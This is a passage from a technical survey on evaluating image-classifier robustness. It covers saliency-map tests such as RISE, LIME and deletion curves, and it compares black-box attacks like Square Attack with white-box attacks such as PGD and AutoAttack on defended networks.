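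An irrelevant cell therefore gets the average score, not zero, and only the differences between cells are meaningful. A LIME-style linear model with a constant term, fitted to the same 16 masks, would give coefficients of 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0, which are easier to interpret.

Both methods average over many combinations, which helps when evidence is duplicated. Suppose instead that the score is 0.9 if A or B is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Hiding any single cell leaves the score unchanged, so a test of one cell at a time would reveal no evidence. Over all 16 masks, RISE gives A and B a value of 0.9 and the other two cells 0.7.

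For photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues generate masks of 7 by 7 cells, keep each cell with probability one half, enlarge the masks smoothly to the size of the image and shift them by a random amount. The smoothing avoids sharp edges, and coarse masks need fewer samples than masks that treat every pixel separately. They sampled 4,000 of the 2⁴⁹ possible patterns for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 with a median of 11 queries at a large budget, so an attack can succeed with far fewer queries than it takes to map the salient regions.

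### Deletion and insertion curves

Nobody knows the correct saliency map for an ordinary network, so researchers test whether a map predicts how the classifier responds to further changes in the image. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two such tests. The deletion test removes pixels from the most to the least important and plots the class's probability against the share of pixels removed. If the map is good, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts with a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so with a good map the probability rises early and the area is large.

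In the additive four-cell example, deleting the cells in the order A, B, C, D lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3 and then to 0.1, where it stays. This order gives an area of 0.25, the reverse order gives 0.75, and a random order gives 0.5 on average. The area can therefore vary widely for the same image and classifier, and 0.25 is impressive only because it is well below the random average.

Petsiuk and colleagues reported these averages on ImageNet. The sliding-window method covers one square after another and records the fall in the score.

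| Method | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | VGG-16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM (white-box) | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE had the best score in every column, ahead even of a method with access to the network's interior. But it used far more queries than LIME, which had 1,000 samples per image, so some of its advantage may have come from the larger sample. The comparison also lacked a random order as a baseline, so it is unclear how much of each score came from the map.

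Two studies show why a map's scores should be compared with those of a random order. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.081 over 200 images, compared with 0.211 for a random order, and an insertion area of 0.888, compared with 0.605. Its maps clearly contained information about the classifier. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant diseases, two Grad-CAM methods had higher insertion areas, 0.932 and 0.925, but a random order reached 0.902. The classifier apparently recognised the disease from almost any part of the leaf, so the insertion test could hardly distinguish a good map from a random one.

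A method can also optimise its map directly for the insertion curve, as *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes. A high insertion score then shows that the chosen pixels suffice to produce the label in the test's sequence of partly restored images, but not that the classifier uses them in the original. In a comparison of maps for segmentation networks, which label every pixel, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that insertion tended to favour broad maps. Altering whole regions gave the best deletion results in that comparison, but also the least stable maps.

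The tests can also give conflicting results. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular measures correlate only weakly, and that the best method by one measure is often the worst by another.

### Are masked images a fair test?

The main objection to LIME, RISE and deletion curves is that classifiers are not trained on half-grey photographs, so a fall in the score may come from the missing content or from the strange appearance of the image. Hiding content can also add evidence. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a green patch that suggests grass and so raises the score for "giraffe", and Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval area on a plain background may look like a balloon. Dabkowski and Gal also constructed a mask that changed an image almost invisibly but made a network stop recognising the tabby cat in it. Such a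 mask is an adversarial perturbation, and the places it darkens need not contain any evidence for "cat".

The size of this problem depends on what replaces the hidden pixels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured it in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They deleted patches in the order given by several maps, using four methods. Three methods replaced the patches with a black value far below any in the data, a white value far above any in the data, or the scan's own minimum. The fourth, attention masking, left the patches out of the transformer's computation. The table gives deletion areas for a random order and three kinds of map. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights.

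| Order of deletion | Black | White | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

All three maps look no better than chance with black patches, but they are clearly better than a random order with attention masking. The extreme black values probably disrupted the classifier so much that their location hardly mattered. Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking of the two best maps depends on the replacement, but the differences between those two maps are well within the uncertainty. Their classifier was right for only 57% of the scans, so the exact figures may not hold for more accurate classifiers.

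Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found larger changes in ranking when they tested over 15 kinds of map on ResNet-50 with different replacements. They partly explain this with a linear classifier. If removed pixels become zero, the best deletion order follows weight times brightness, as RISE does. If removal means adding random noise, the best order follows the gradient. In the wolf example, the first order starts with the snow and the second with the trees. However, their proof uses noise between 0 and 1, which brightens pixels on average, so the order that lowers the score fastest should start with the most negative weights, not simply the largest ones. The choice of replacement thus partly decides whether the test measures evidence or sensitivity.

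The ranking by insertion was more stable in their experiments, but worryingly, this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images still far from anything the network had been trained on. The deletion score came mostly from images close to normal ones. Insertion may therefore give the highest score to whichever map makes a strange image look normal soonest.

One proposed remedy is to retrain the classifier on images with the important pixels removed, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar (ROAR). Poolpol and colleagues recount that several kinds of map did little better in this test than a random ordering of the pixels. But the retrained classifier is a different one and may have learned to use other evidence. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class, since a bird-shaped gap still suggests a bird. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*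 (2026) describes a later method, ROAD, which addresses this by filling the gaps with estimated content instead of retraining.

Picard and colleagues instead generate, for each network, a replacement image that activates none of the features in the network's second-to-last layer. They report that it balances removing information with keeping the image ordinary better than existing replacements do. Like attention masking, this needs access to the network's interior, and retraining needs its training data, so a black-box tester can use none of these methods on someone else's classifier. The tester can still repeat the test with several replacements, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) does by averaging over black, mean-coloured and blurred ones. It would be better to report the results separately, because an average can hide the fact that a map works only with black patches. Dabkowski and Gal suggest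 another black-box check, in which the tester crops the image to the chosen region, enlarges the crop and sees whether the classifier still recognises the class.

The objection applies to claims about which regions the classifier uses as evidence, and much less to measurements of robustness. An adversarial example may be as unlike the training images as a masked image is, but the classifier still gets it wrong, and the test is meant to find such errors.

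### Repeating the run

If a map changes when only the random seed changes, part of it is noise, as was the difference between C and D in the four-mask example. Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE three times and report standard deviations of 0.0005 for ResNet-50's deletion score and 0.0025 for VGG-16's, so the average over thousands of images hardly varies. The individual maps could vary much more, and they do show some with noisy backgrounds. Running the method twice on the same image with different seeds, then comparing how the two maps rank the pixels, would test this directly.

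Small changes to the image can also alter a map. Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Explainers in the Wild*, compared LIME's maps for 70 ImageNet photographs and for versions distorted by, for example, noise, fog or compression. They kept only pairs in which Inception-v3 gave both images the same top two classes. The maps could still differ drastically, partly because the distortion changed the segments. The average squared difference between maps was 1,181 when LIME used the usual distance D, and 739 and 756 when it used two distances modelled on human vision.

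This improvement may not mean that the maps agree better about which segments matter. Changing D also changes the samples' total weight, and with less weight, the penalty in the regression shrinks all the coefficients towards zero, which by itself reduces the difference between two maps. Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez also did not compare two runs on the same undistorted photograph, so some of the difference may be due to sampling.

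Repeatability is necessary but proves little by itself. A map that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly repeatable.

### Randomising the classifier

If a saliency map describes the classifier, it should change when the classifier does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of networks with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output layer, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95%.

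Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it computes the gradient, produced almost the same map even after all the weights had been randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier. Maps that multiply the gradient by the image changed by an intermediate amount. After much of the network had been randomised, the signs of their values no longer matched those in the original map, but the outline of a bird remained visible because it came from the image itself. Someone judging by eye might have accepted such a map as an explanation.

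*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's outcome depends on the task. If each image contains a single object, a map of a random network and a correct map may both highlight it. The paper therefore uses images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and not for the random one, so failing the original test is not conclusive. An advantage of the two-object test is that the correct answer is known, as it was for the wolf classifier.

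An outside tester cannot randomise a hosted classifier's weights, but can run the same search on a second classifier or for a second class. SIFT's initial map would stay the same in either comparison, because it depends only on the image. If a search finds the same region for every classifier, the region probably reflects the image or the search procedure.

Agreement with a gradient map supports a test's result less than it seems to. For the wolf photograph, a correct removal test and a correct gradient map identify different regions as the most important. Two maps can also agree because both give more weight to the centre of the image.

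### When a region from a robustness test is salient

A search always ranks some pixels highest. LocSearchAdv changes the five best candidates in each round, even if all the candidates have nearly the same effect. The queries that selected a region therefore cannot prove that it affects the classifier more than other regions do, and the tester needs new queries to check this.

To show that a region is sensitive, a tester could apply fresh random changes of a fixed size to it and to control regions of the same size, shape and distance from the centre, then compare how far the margin rises. The probability that the region would show a larger rise than all of 19 randomly chosen controls by chance is 1 in 20, and with 99 controls it is 1 in 100. The result should hold for several seeds and at least one other search method, since a search method may favour regions where its own kind of change works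 best.

Another check starts from the finished adversarial example. Suppose a search changed 200 pixels, 46 of them in the supposedly salient region. The tester restores those 46 to their original values and submits the image, then does the same with random sets of 46 other changed pixels. If the correct label returns only when the region's pixels are restored, the changes in that region were necessary for this error. The check takes only a few dozen queries, even for a hosted classifier.

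None of this shows that the region contains the evidence for the original label. To show that, a tester has to remove the region's content, using more than one kind of replacement, and find that the score falls further than when the same is done to control regions. A tester who has only the adversarial example can say only that the classifier is easy to mislead in that region.

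## Side-by-side comparisons with white-box attacks

A white-box tester can do everything a black-box tester can by ignoring the classifier's parameters and submitting images. The best possible white-box test therefore finds at least as many errors as the best possible black-box test. But an individual black-box attack often finds more errors than an individual white-box attack. If a black-box attack causes an error on an image where a gradient attack failed, the gradient attack missed an adversarial example.

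### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two attacks are comparable only if they target the same trained network, on the same images, with the same norm and perturbation budget. The tester should also use the same rule for both attacks when handling images that the network misclassified before any attack. Several comparisons described earlier don't meet these standards. FGSM and LocSearchAdv made very different kinds of change, the SIFT-guided search was first compared with figures from another paper, and DeepPAC's radius is an estimate, whereas PGD's comes from actual errors.

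The choice of loss also affects the comparison. Square Attack uses a margin loss, while PGD usually uses cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. If PGD does worse, the cause may be its loss rather than its use of gradients.

Effort is the hardest condition to equalise. A query takes one forward pass through the network, and a gradient step takes a forward and a backward pass. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, a common rule of thumb, then 100 PGD steps are equivalent to 300 queries, and 10,000 queries are equivalent to about 33 such PGD runs. This conversion is useful to the network's owner but means little to an outsider, who cannot obtain gradients.

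Dong and colleagues came close to these conditions on CIFAR-10. They ran every attack with a budget of 8/255 in L∞ and allowed the score-based attacks up to 20,000 queries per image. Where a defence made the gradient unavailable or random, they gave the white-box attacks an approximate or averaged gradient. The table shows the accuracy of three defended networks under four conditions.

| Defence | Unaltered images | BIM (white-box) | NES (black-box) | NATTACK (black-box) |
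|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.3% | 48.3% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| RSE | 86.1% | 23.5% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| ADP | 94.1% | 12.2% | 12.1% | 2.4% |

BIM is PGD without a random start. NES estimates the gradient from the model's scores on random samples around the image, and NATTACK learns a distribution of changes that are likely to cause an error. RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions. ADP combines several networks trained to make diverse predictions.

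For the adversarially trained network, BIM and NATTACK gave almost the same accuracy. Testing with NES alone would have overestimated this accuracy by at least 17 percentage points. For RSE, the white-box attack caused far more errors than either black-box attack. For ADP, NATTACK caused errors on at least 9.8% of the images that BIM had left correctly classified. Dong and colleagues used the same attack settings for every defence, which makes the comparison even but may have left some attacks weaker than necessary.

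### Gradient masking in one dimension

A gradient attack can miss nearby errors because of gradient masking, which makes a classifier's gradients useless without removing its adversarial examples. For example, a classifier might take a single brightness value, round it down to one decimal place and answer "bright" if the result is at least 0.5. For a dark input, let the margin be the rounded brightness minus 0.45, so that the classifier errs when the margin is positive.

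An input of 0.48 rounds down to 0.4, which gives a margin of −0.05. With a budget of 0.03, an adversarial example exists at 0.51, where the margin is +0.05. But the rounded value is the same for all inputs between 0.4 and 0.5, so the gradient at 0.48 is zero. FGSM moves the input by the budget times the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the input doesn't change. The same happens with PGD if it starts from the original input.

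A random search that tries changes of 0.03 up and down finds the error within two queries. If it tries changes of 0.01 instead, the output is no different at 0.47 or 0.49, and the search has nothing to guide it. Gradient masking can therefore defeat black-box attacks too, particularly those that estimate the gradient from tiny changes, as Andriushchenko and colleagues point out.

A white-box tester who knows about the rounding can easily work around it by treating the rounding step in the backward pass as if it left its input unchanged. The slope is then 1 instead of 0, and one FGSM step reaches 0.51. Dong and colleagues use the same idea in their approximate gradients.

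Thermometer encoding, a real defence of this kind, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros before it reaches the network. With ten levels, every value from 0.30 up to 0.40 becomes three ones followed by seven zeros. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network that combined this encoding with adversarial training. They added various amounts of noise to the test images, recorded the network's logits, and trained ordinary networks with usable gradients as surrogates to reproduce them. Using four surrogates together, the attack found an adversarial example for each of 100 images, with an average L2 change of 2.79. Single surrogates succeeded on 96% to 99% of the images, with average changes of about 3.5.

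Hashemi and colleagues also compared their black-box method with Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on an undefended MNIST network, where nothing masks the gradient. Their method needed an average L2 change of 1.57, about a quarter larger than the white-box attack's 1.25. Without the noisy copies in the surrogate's training data, their method's average was 3.10.

### Square Attack on defended networks

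Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, on two adversarially trained MNIST networks that many researchers had already tried to break. They compared their results with the lowest published robust accuracies, which came mostly from white-box attacks. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 88.25%, just above the record of 88.13%. On a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, it lowered the record from 93.33% to 92.58%.

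To get these results, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the attack 50 times per image with up to 20,000 queries per run, so an image that withstood every run could take up to a million queries. The white-box attacks that set the records had no limit on computation either. The comparison therefore shows that random search can match gradient attacks on these networks, but not that it needs less computation.

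The differences were much larger for L2 attacks on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks, which were not trained to resist them. The table shows robust accuracy at three perturbation budgets, with up to 10,000 queries for each black-box attack.

| L2 budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | SignHunter | SimBA | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 95.9% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 16.7% |
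| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 75.8% | 32.4% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 93.8% | 58.1% | 12.5% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 random starts left 36.0% of the images correctly classified, and a single run of Square Attack left 2.4%. At least a third of the images therefore had adversarial examples that all 100 runs of PGD missed. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking.

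SimBA and SignHunter also avoid gradients, but they did worse than PGD with 100 starts at every budget. SignHunter failed because its L2 version considers only changes that alter every pixel by the same amount. With a budget of 2.5 and 784 pixels, that amount is 2.5/28, or about 0.09. The networks had learned to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, so SignHunter searched mainly among the changes they resisted best. Square Attack's L2 version concentrates its changes in small windows, so it can change individual pixels much more.

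More restarts can also overcome masking. Clean Logit Pairing (CLP) and Logit Squeezing (LSQ) are defences that restrain a network's logits during training. The next table gives robust accuracy under L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. PGD had up to 10,000 starts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, while Square Attack had a single run of up to 20,000 queries.

| Network | PGD, 1 start | PGD, many starts | Square Attack |
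|---|---|---|---|
| CLP, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| LSQ, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| CLP, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| LSQ, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

A single PGD run put the robust accuracy of the LSQ network on MNIST at 70.6%. The gradients were unhelpful from most starting points but not all, and with enough starts PGD did better than Square Attack on three of the four networks. Square Attack also showed that the single-run figure was too high, with a fraction of the computation.

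### AutoAttack and the combined estimate

A tester rarely knows in advance whether a network masks its gradients. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, therefore runs a fixed set of four attacks without tuning them for each network:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- **APGD with the DLR loss** uses the same steps but divides the difference between the two most relevant logits by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits.
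- **FAB** treats the network as linear near the current image, steps to the estimated boundary between classes and stays close to the original, so it looks for a small change instead of using the whole budget.
- **Square Attack** is the random search described earlier.

The DLR loss keeps very large logits from weakening an attack. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 8 and the next two classes have 5 and 2. The loss is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2), or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves the predicted label and this loss unchanged. But it raises the probability of the correct class to within about 10⁻¹³ of 1, where the gradient of the cross-entropy almost vanishes.

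APGD and FAB both follow gradients, so gradient masking can make both fail. Square Attack fails for other reasons, such as having too few queries or needing changes that squares cannot easily produce. It adds the most to a set of attacks when the others share a weakness, even if it finds fewer errors by itself.

Suppose a network classifies 100 images correctly. A gradient attack causes errors on 40 of them and Square Attack on 32, including five that the gradient attack missed. Together they cause errors on 45 images, so robust accuracy is at most 55%. The gradient attack alone would have given 60% and Square Attack alone 68%. The combined estimate also depends on how many images the two attacks share. It would be 60% if all of Square Attack's 32 images were among the gradient attack's 40, and 28% if none were. The tester can save queries by running Square Attack only on the 60 images still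 classified correctly after the gradient attack, because a second error on the same image does not change the estimate.

In AutoAttack's first large test, Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 networks from published papers on defences. In all but one case, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, Square Attack outperformed the white-box attacks on all nine MNIST networks in this evaluation.

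RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and others started in 2020, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. For ImageNet networks, it limits L∞ perturbations to 4/255. Djilani and colleagues list accuracies from 59.56% for Swin-L, a large vision transformer that ranked first, to 25.32% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that ranked twenty-first. Using the same test makes the entries comparable, but it also lets developers tune their defenses to that test. A network can resist AutoAttack's four attacks and still fail against an attack designed for it.

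### Noise that defeats queries but not gradients

Some defences make queries less informative but leave the gradient useful, which is the opposite of gradient masking. Suppose the owner of the 784-pixel linear classifier from the first section adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1ε to every pixel of each submitted image. The noise shifts the total by about 2.8ε*m* per query, which almost never changes the label because the total starts at 392ε*m*.

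A search that changes one pixel by ε moves the total by only ε*m*. It evaluates the change by comparing two noisy totals, whose difference has a standard deviation of about 4ε*m*, so it gets the direction of the effect wrong for about 40% of changes. A white-box tester reads the signs of the weights and moves every pixel by 0.51ε in the harmful direction, which causes an error in more than 99% of queries. The noise has hardly changed the classifier's robustness, but a black-box tester might conclude that it had.

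The black-box tester can reduce the noise by submitting each image several times and averaging the scores. With ten copies, the tester misjudges about 21% of the changes, and with 100 copies fewer than 1%. The tester can also alter more pixels at once. Altering 49 typically moves the total by 7ε*m*, which is easier to distinguish from the noise.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied this defence on real networks. Their analysis identifies the ratio between the defender's noise and the attacker's trial changes as the main factor. For search-based attacks, they prove that the probability of misjudging a change is at most

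2*L*ν√*d* / |*h*|

where *L* limits how fast the loss can change per unit of L2 distance, ν is the standard deviation of the noise, *d* is the number of input values and *h* is the true change in the loss. This does not prove that the defence works, since an upper bound on the search's mistakes can be high even when mistakes are rare. For the linear example it comes to about 157, which says nothing about a probability. The experiments are better evidence.

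In those experiments, Qin and colleagues tuned the attacks to the defence, including the number of repeated queries. On a large CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.05, noise raised Square Attack's failure rate from 2% to 11.6% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 96.60% to 93.60%. Training the network further on noisy images let them add more noise, and the failure rate rose to 37.8%, with an accuracy of 92.40%. Square Attack failed more often, at 49.9%, against an adversarially trained network without noise, but that network's accuracy was lower, at 89.48%. Adding noise to it raised the failure rate to 73.0% and lowered its accuracy to 87.40%.

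Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add noise to the network's hidden layers instead of its input. They argue that the best layer is one where noise strongly disturbs the attacker's loss without reducing accuracy much. On ImageNet, Square Attack with 10,000 queries reduced accuracy to 0.2% for an undefended ResNet-50 and 41.5% for one with noise. For DeiT, a vision transformer, the figures were 0.0% and 69.1%. The noise lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only one or two percentage points.

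Both groups then let the attacks average ten copies of each image. The next table compares this with ordinary Square Attack, with a limit of 10,000 queries for both. Higher figures mean the attack did worse.

| Defence and dataset | Measure | One copy | Ten copies, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, CIFAR-10 (Qin and colleagues) | Attack failure rate | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Input noise, ImageNet (Qin and colleagues) | Attack failure rate | 35.3% | 17.1% |
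| Input noise, VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 (Nguyen and colleagues) | Accuracy under attack | 27.1% | 3.2% |
| Hidden-layer noise, VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 (Nguyen and colleagues) | Accuracy under attack | 58.4% | 23.1% |

Averaging cut the number of steps Square Attack could take to a tenth, but still removed more than half of the apparent robustness in every row. It did not help NES on ImageNet, where the attack's failure rate rose slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%, because it ran out of queries sooner.

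Qin et al. and Nguyen et al. concentrate on query-based attacks, so their figures measure resistance to those attacks, not robust accuracy. A white-box tester can switch off the noise and attack the underlying network. Nguyen et al. assume in their analysis that the noise leaves the average output unchanged, in which case an adversarial example for the network without noise also misleads the noisy network on average. Gradient attacks fool a network without robust training on nearly every image, so the true robust accuracy of the noisy DeiT is probably far below 69.1%.

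RSE's accuracy was 79.7% under NES, a black-box attack, but 23.5% under BIM, a white-box attack that used gradients averaged over the noise. The median distance at which each attack found an error differed by a larger factor, at 0.293 for NES and 0.018 for BIM. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where two randomised defences had higher accuracy than most other defences under query-based attacks.

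Surrogates can also reduce the effect of the noise, because a surrogate trained on many noisy outputs learns something close to their average. Hashemi and colleagues tried this on a defence that blanks out half of an MNIST image's pixels at random for each query. Its inventors had reported that it resisted 71.44% of adversarial examples with a budget of 0.25 in L∞. Hashemi and colleagues found adversarial examples for 94 of 100 images with the same budget. They counted an image as adversarial if the classifier got it wrong in more than half of 100 runs. With a threshold of 90 runs, they still succeeded on 75 images.

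A defence called AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) also misleads score-based attacks, but without adding randomness. It adjusts the scores to point the attack in the wrong direction and leaves the labels unchanged. Attacks that use only labels don't use the scores, so the adjustment doesn't mislead them. Nguyen and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 VGG-19 with SignFlip, a label-only attack, and measured an accuracy of 6.4% without AAA and 5.7% with it.

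### Thirteen black-box attacks on defended ImageNet networks

These defences show that resisting black-box attacks does not imply resisting white-box ones. Djilani and colleagues tested whether networks that withstand white-box attacks also withstand black-box ones. They first ran 13 black-box attacks on a ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training, then extended the comparison to nine defended networks from RobustBench (eight defences, according to the abstract). The attacks had a perturbation budget of 4/255 and used 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

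Adversarial training alone stopped most of the attacks. TREMBA, which searches a compressed space of changes learned from surrogates, succeeded on 89.56% of images against an undefended ResNet-50 and 3.56% against the adversarially trained one. The success rate of BASES, the search over weighted surrogates described earlier, fell from 81.08% to 2.83%. The next table gives success rates against five of the defended networks. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were adversarially trained with much more data augmentation and pretraining.

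| Network | AutoAttack | Square Attack | TREMBA | BASES | Best attack without queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.06% | 2.36% | 2.27% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 3.56% | 2.83% | 2.92% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.22% | 2.35% | 2.78% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.47% | 1.16% | 1.07% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.25% | 1.26% | 1.14% |

These success rates do not add up to 100% with RobustBench's robust accuracies, which also count a network's original mistakes.

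Square Attack was the strongest black-box attack on all five networks but found only about a third to two fifths as many errors as AutoAttack. The paper treats AutoAttack as a white-box attack, although Square Attack is one of its components. On Swin-L, AutoAttack succeeded on 25.98% of the images. If Square Attack performed about as well inside AutoAttack as it did on its own, it was the only component to succeed on at most 8.65% of the images. The actual share was probably much smaller, because gradient attacks tend to find the easier errors too. A leaderboard would have to publish the number of images on which only Square Attack succeeded to show how often it changes the result.

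Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness to AutoAttack can serve as a proxy for robustness to black-box attacks. Their figures support this best for Square Attack, which ranks the five networks above, and two smaller versions of ConvNeXt and Swin, in the same order as AutoAttack. However, Square Attack's success rates on the four strongest networks differ by only 0.34 percentage points, so their order may be accidental. The transfer attacks do not follow the ranking closely, and several of them succeeded slightly more often on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on ResNet-18, although AutoAttack found fewer errors on ResNet-50.

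One clear exception was a network that combines an adversarially trained Swin-L with a normally trained ConvNeXt. It ranked second on RobustBench, with a robust accuracy of 58.50%, yet BASES and several transfer attacks fooled it more often than networks with only standard adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ConvNeXt made it vulnerable, since the surrogates in these attacks were also normally trained. A high RobustBench rank is therefore weaker evidence of resistance to transfer attacks when part of the system has had no robust training.

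The low success rates are partly due to the choice of surrogates. When Djilani and colleagues added a robust surrogate to the ensemble used by BASES, its success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, higher than Square Attack's. Another transfer attack, GHOST, rose from 0.53% to 8.16% when they replaced its ordinary surrogate with a robust one. The gradients of robust surrogates also aligned better with those of robust targets, even when the architectures differed. However, robust surrogates lowered success rates against the undefended ResNet-50 by an average of 35.19 percentage points.

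More recent comparisons support the first of these findings and qualify the second. According to Djilani and colleagues, BlackboxBench (2025), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, found that examples transfer better between networks with similar training. In the 2025 experiments described earlier, Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained sources worked better than ordinary ones against adversarially trained targets. But they found that such sources were modestly better against ordinary targets too, perhaps because their robust networks had only mild adversarial training and so resembled ordinary networks more closely.

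Newer transfer attacks may also do better than those in the benchmark. In the 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues, OPS misled ViT about six times as often as the momentum attack that Djilani and colleagues include. Those targets were undefended and the allowed perturbation was four times as large, so the size of the gain on RobustBench networks at 4/255 is unknown. More queries may also help. In one comparison, doubling TREMBA's queries raised its success rate on the defended ResNet-50 from 32.67% to 37.79%, though Djilani and colleagues call the effect of extra queries negligible.

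### How to read each result

**The white-box attack gives lower accuracy.** This is expected, and the white-box figure is the better estimate of robust accuracy. The black-box figure is still useful to an operator who wants to know what an outsider could do with a given number of queries. Before relying on it, the tester should find out why the black-box attack did worse. If averaging repeated queries closes much of the gap, noise was masking the classifier's errors. If a robust surrogate closes it, the original surrogate was a poor match. A defence based on noise loses most of its value if the parameters leak.

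If the black-box attack gives lower accuracy than the gradient attack, the gradient attack has missed errors and its accuracy figure is too high. The tester should check that the black-box examples stay within the budget and are still misclassified after rounding to valid pixel values, then report the lower figure and repair the white-box test. More random starts were enough for the CLP networks. A network with very large logits may need a different loss, and one with a rounding step needs an approximate gradient. The repaired attack may then find errors that both earlier attacks missed. The result does not mean that access to the parameters is a disadvantage.

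Similar accuracy under a white-box and a black-box attack is reassuring if the attacks work in different ways and each had enough steps or queries, as with BIM and NATTACK on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The figure may still be too high, because both attacks may miss the same errors. Two attacks can also give the same accuracy while causing errors on different images. If each causes errors on 40 of 100 images, and only 30 of those images are the same, each gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but counting errors from either attack lowers it to 50%.
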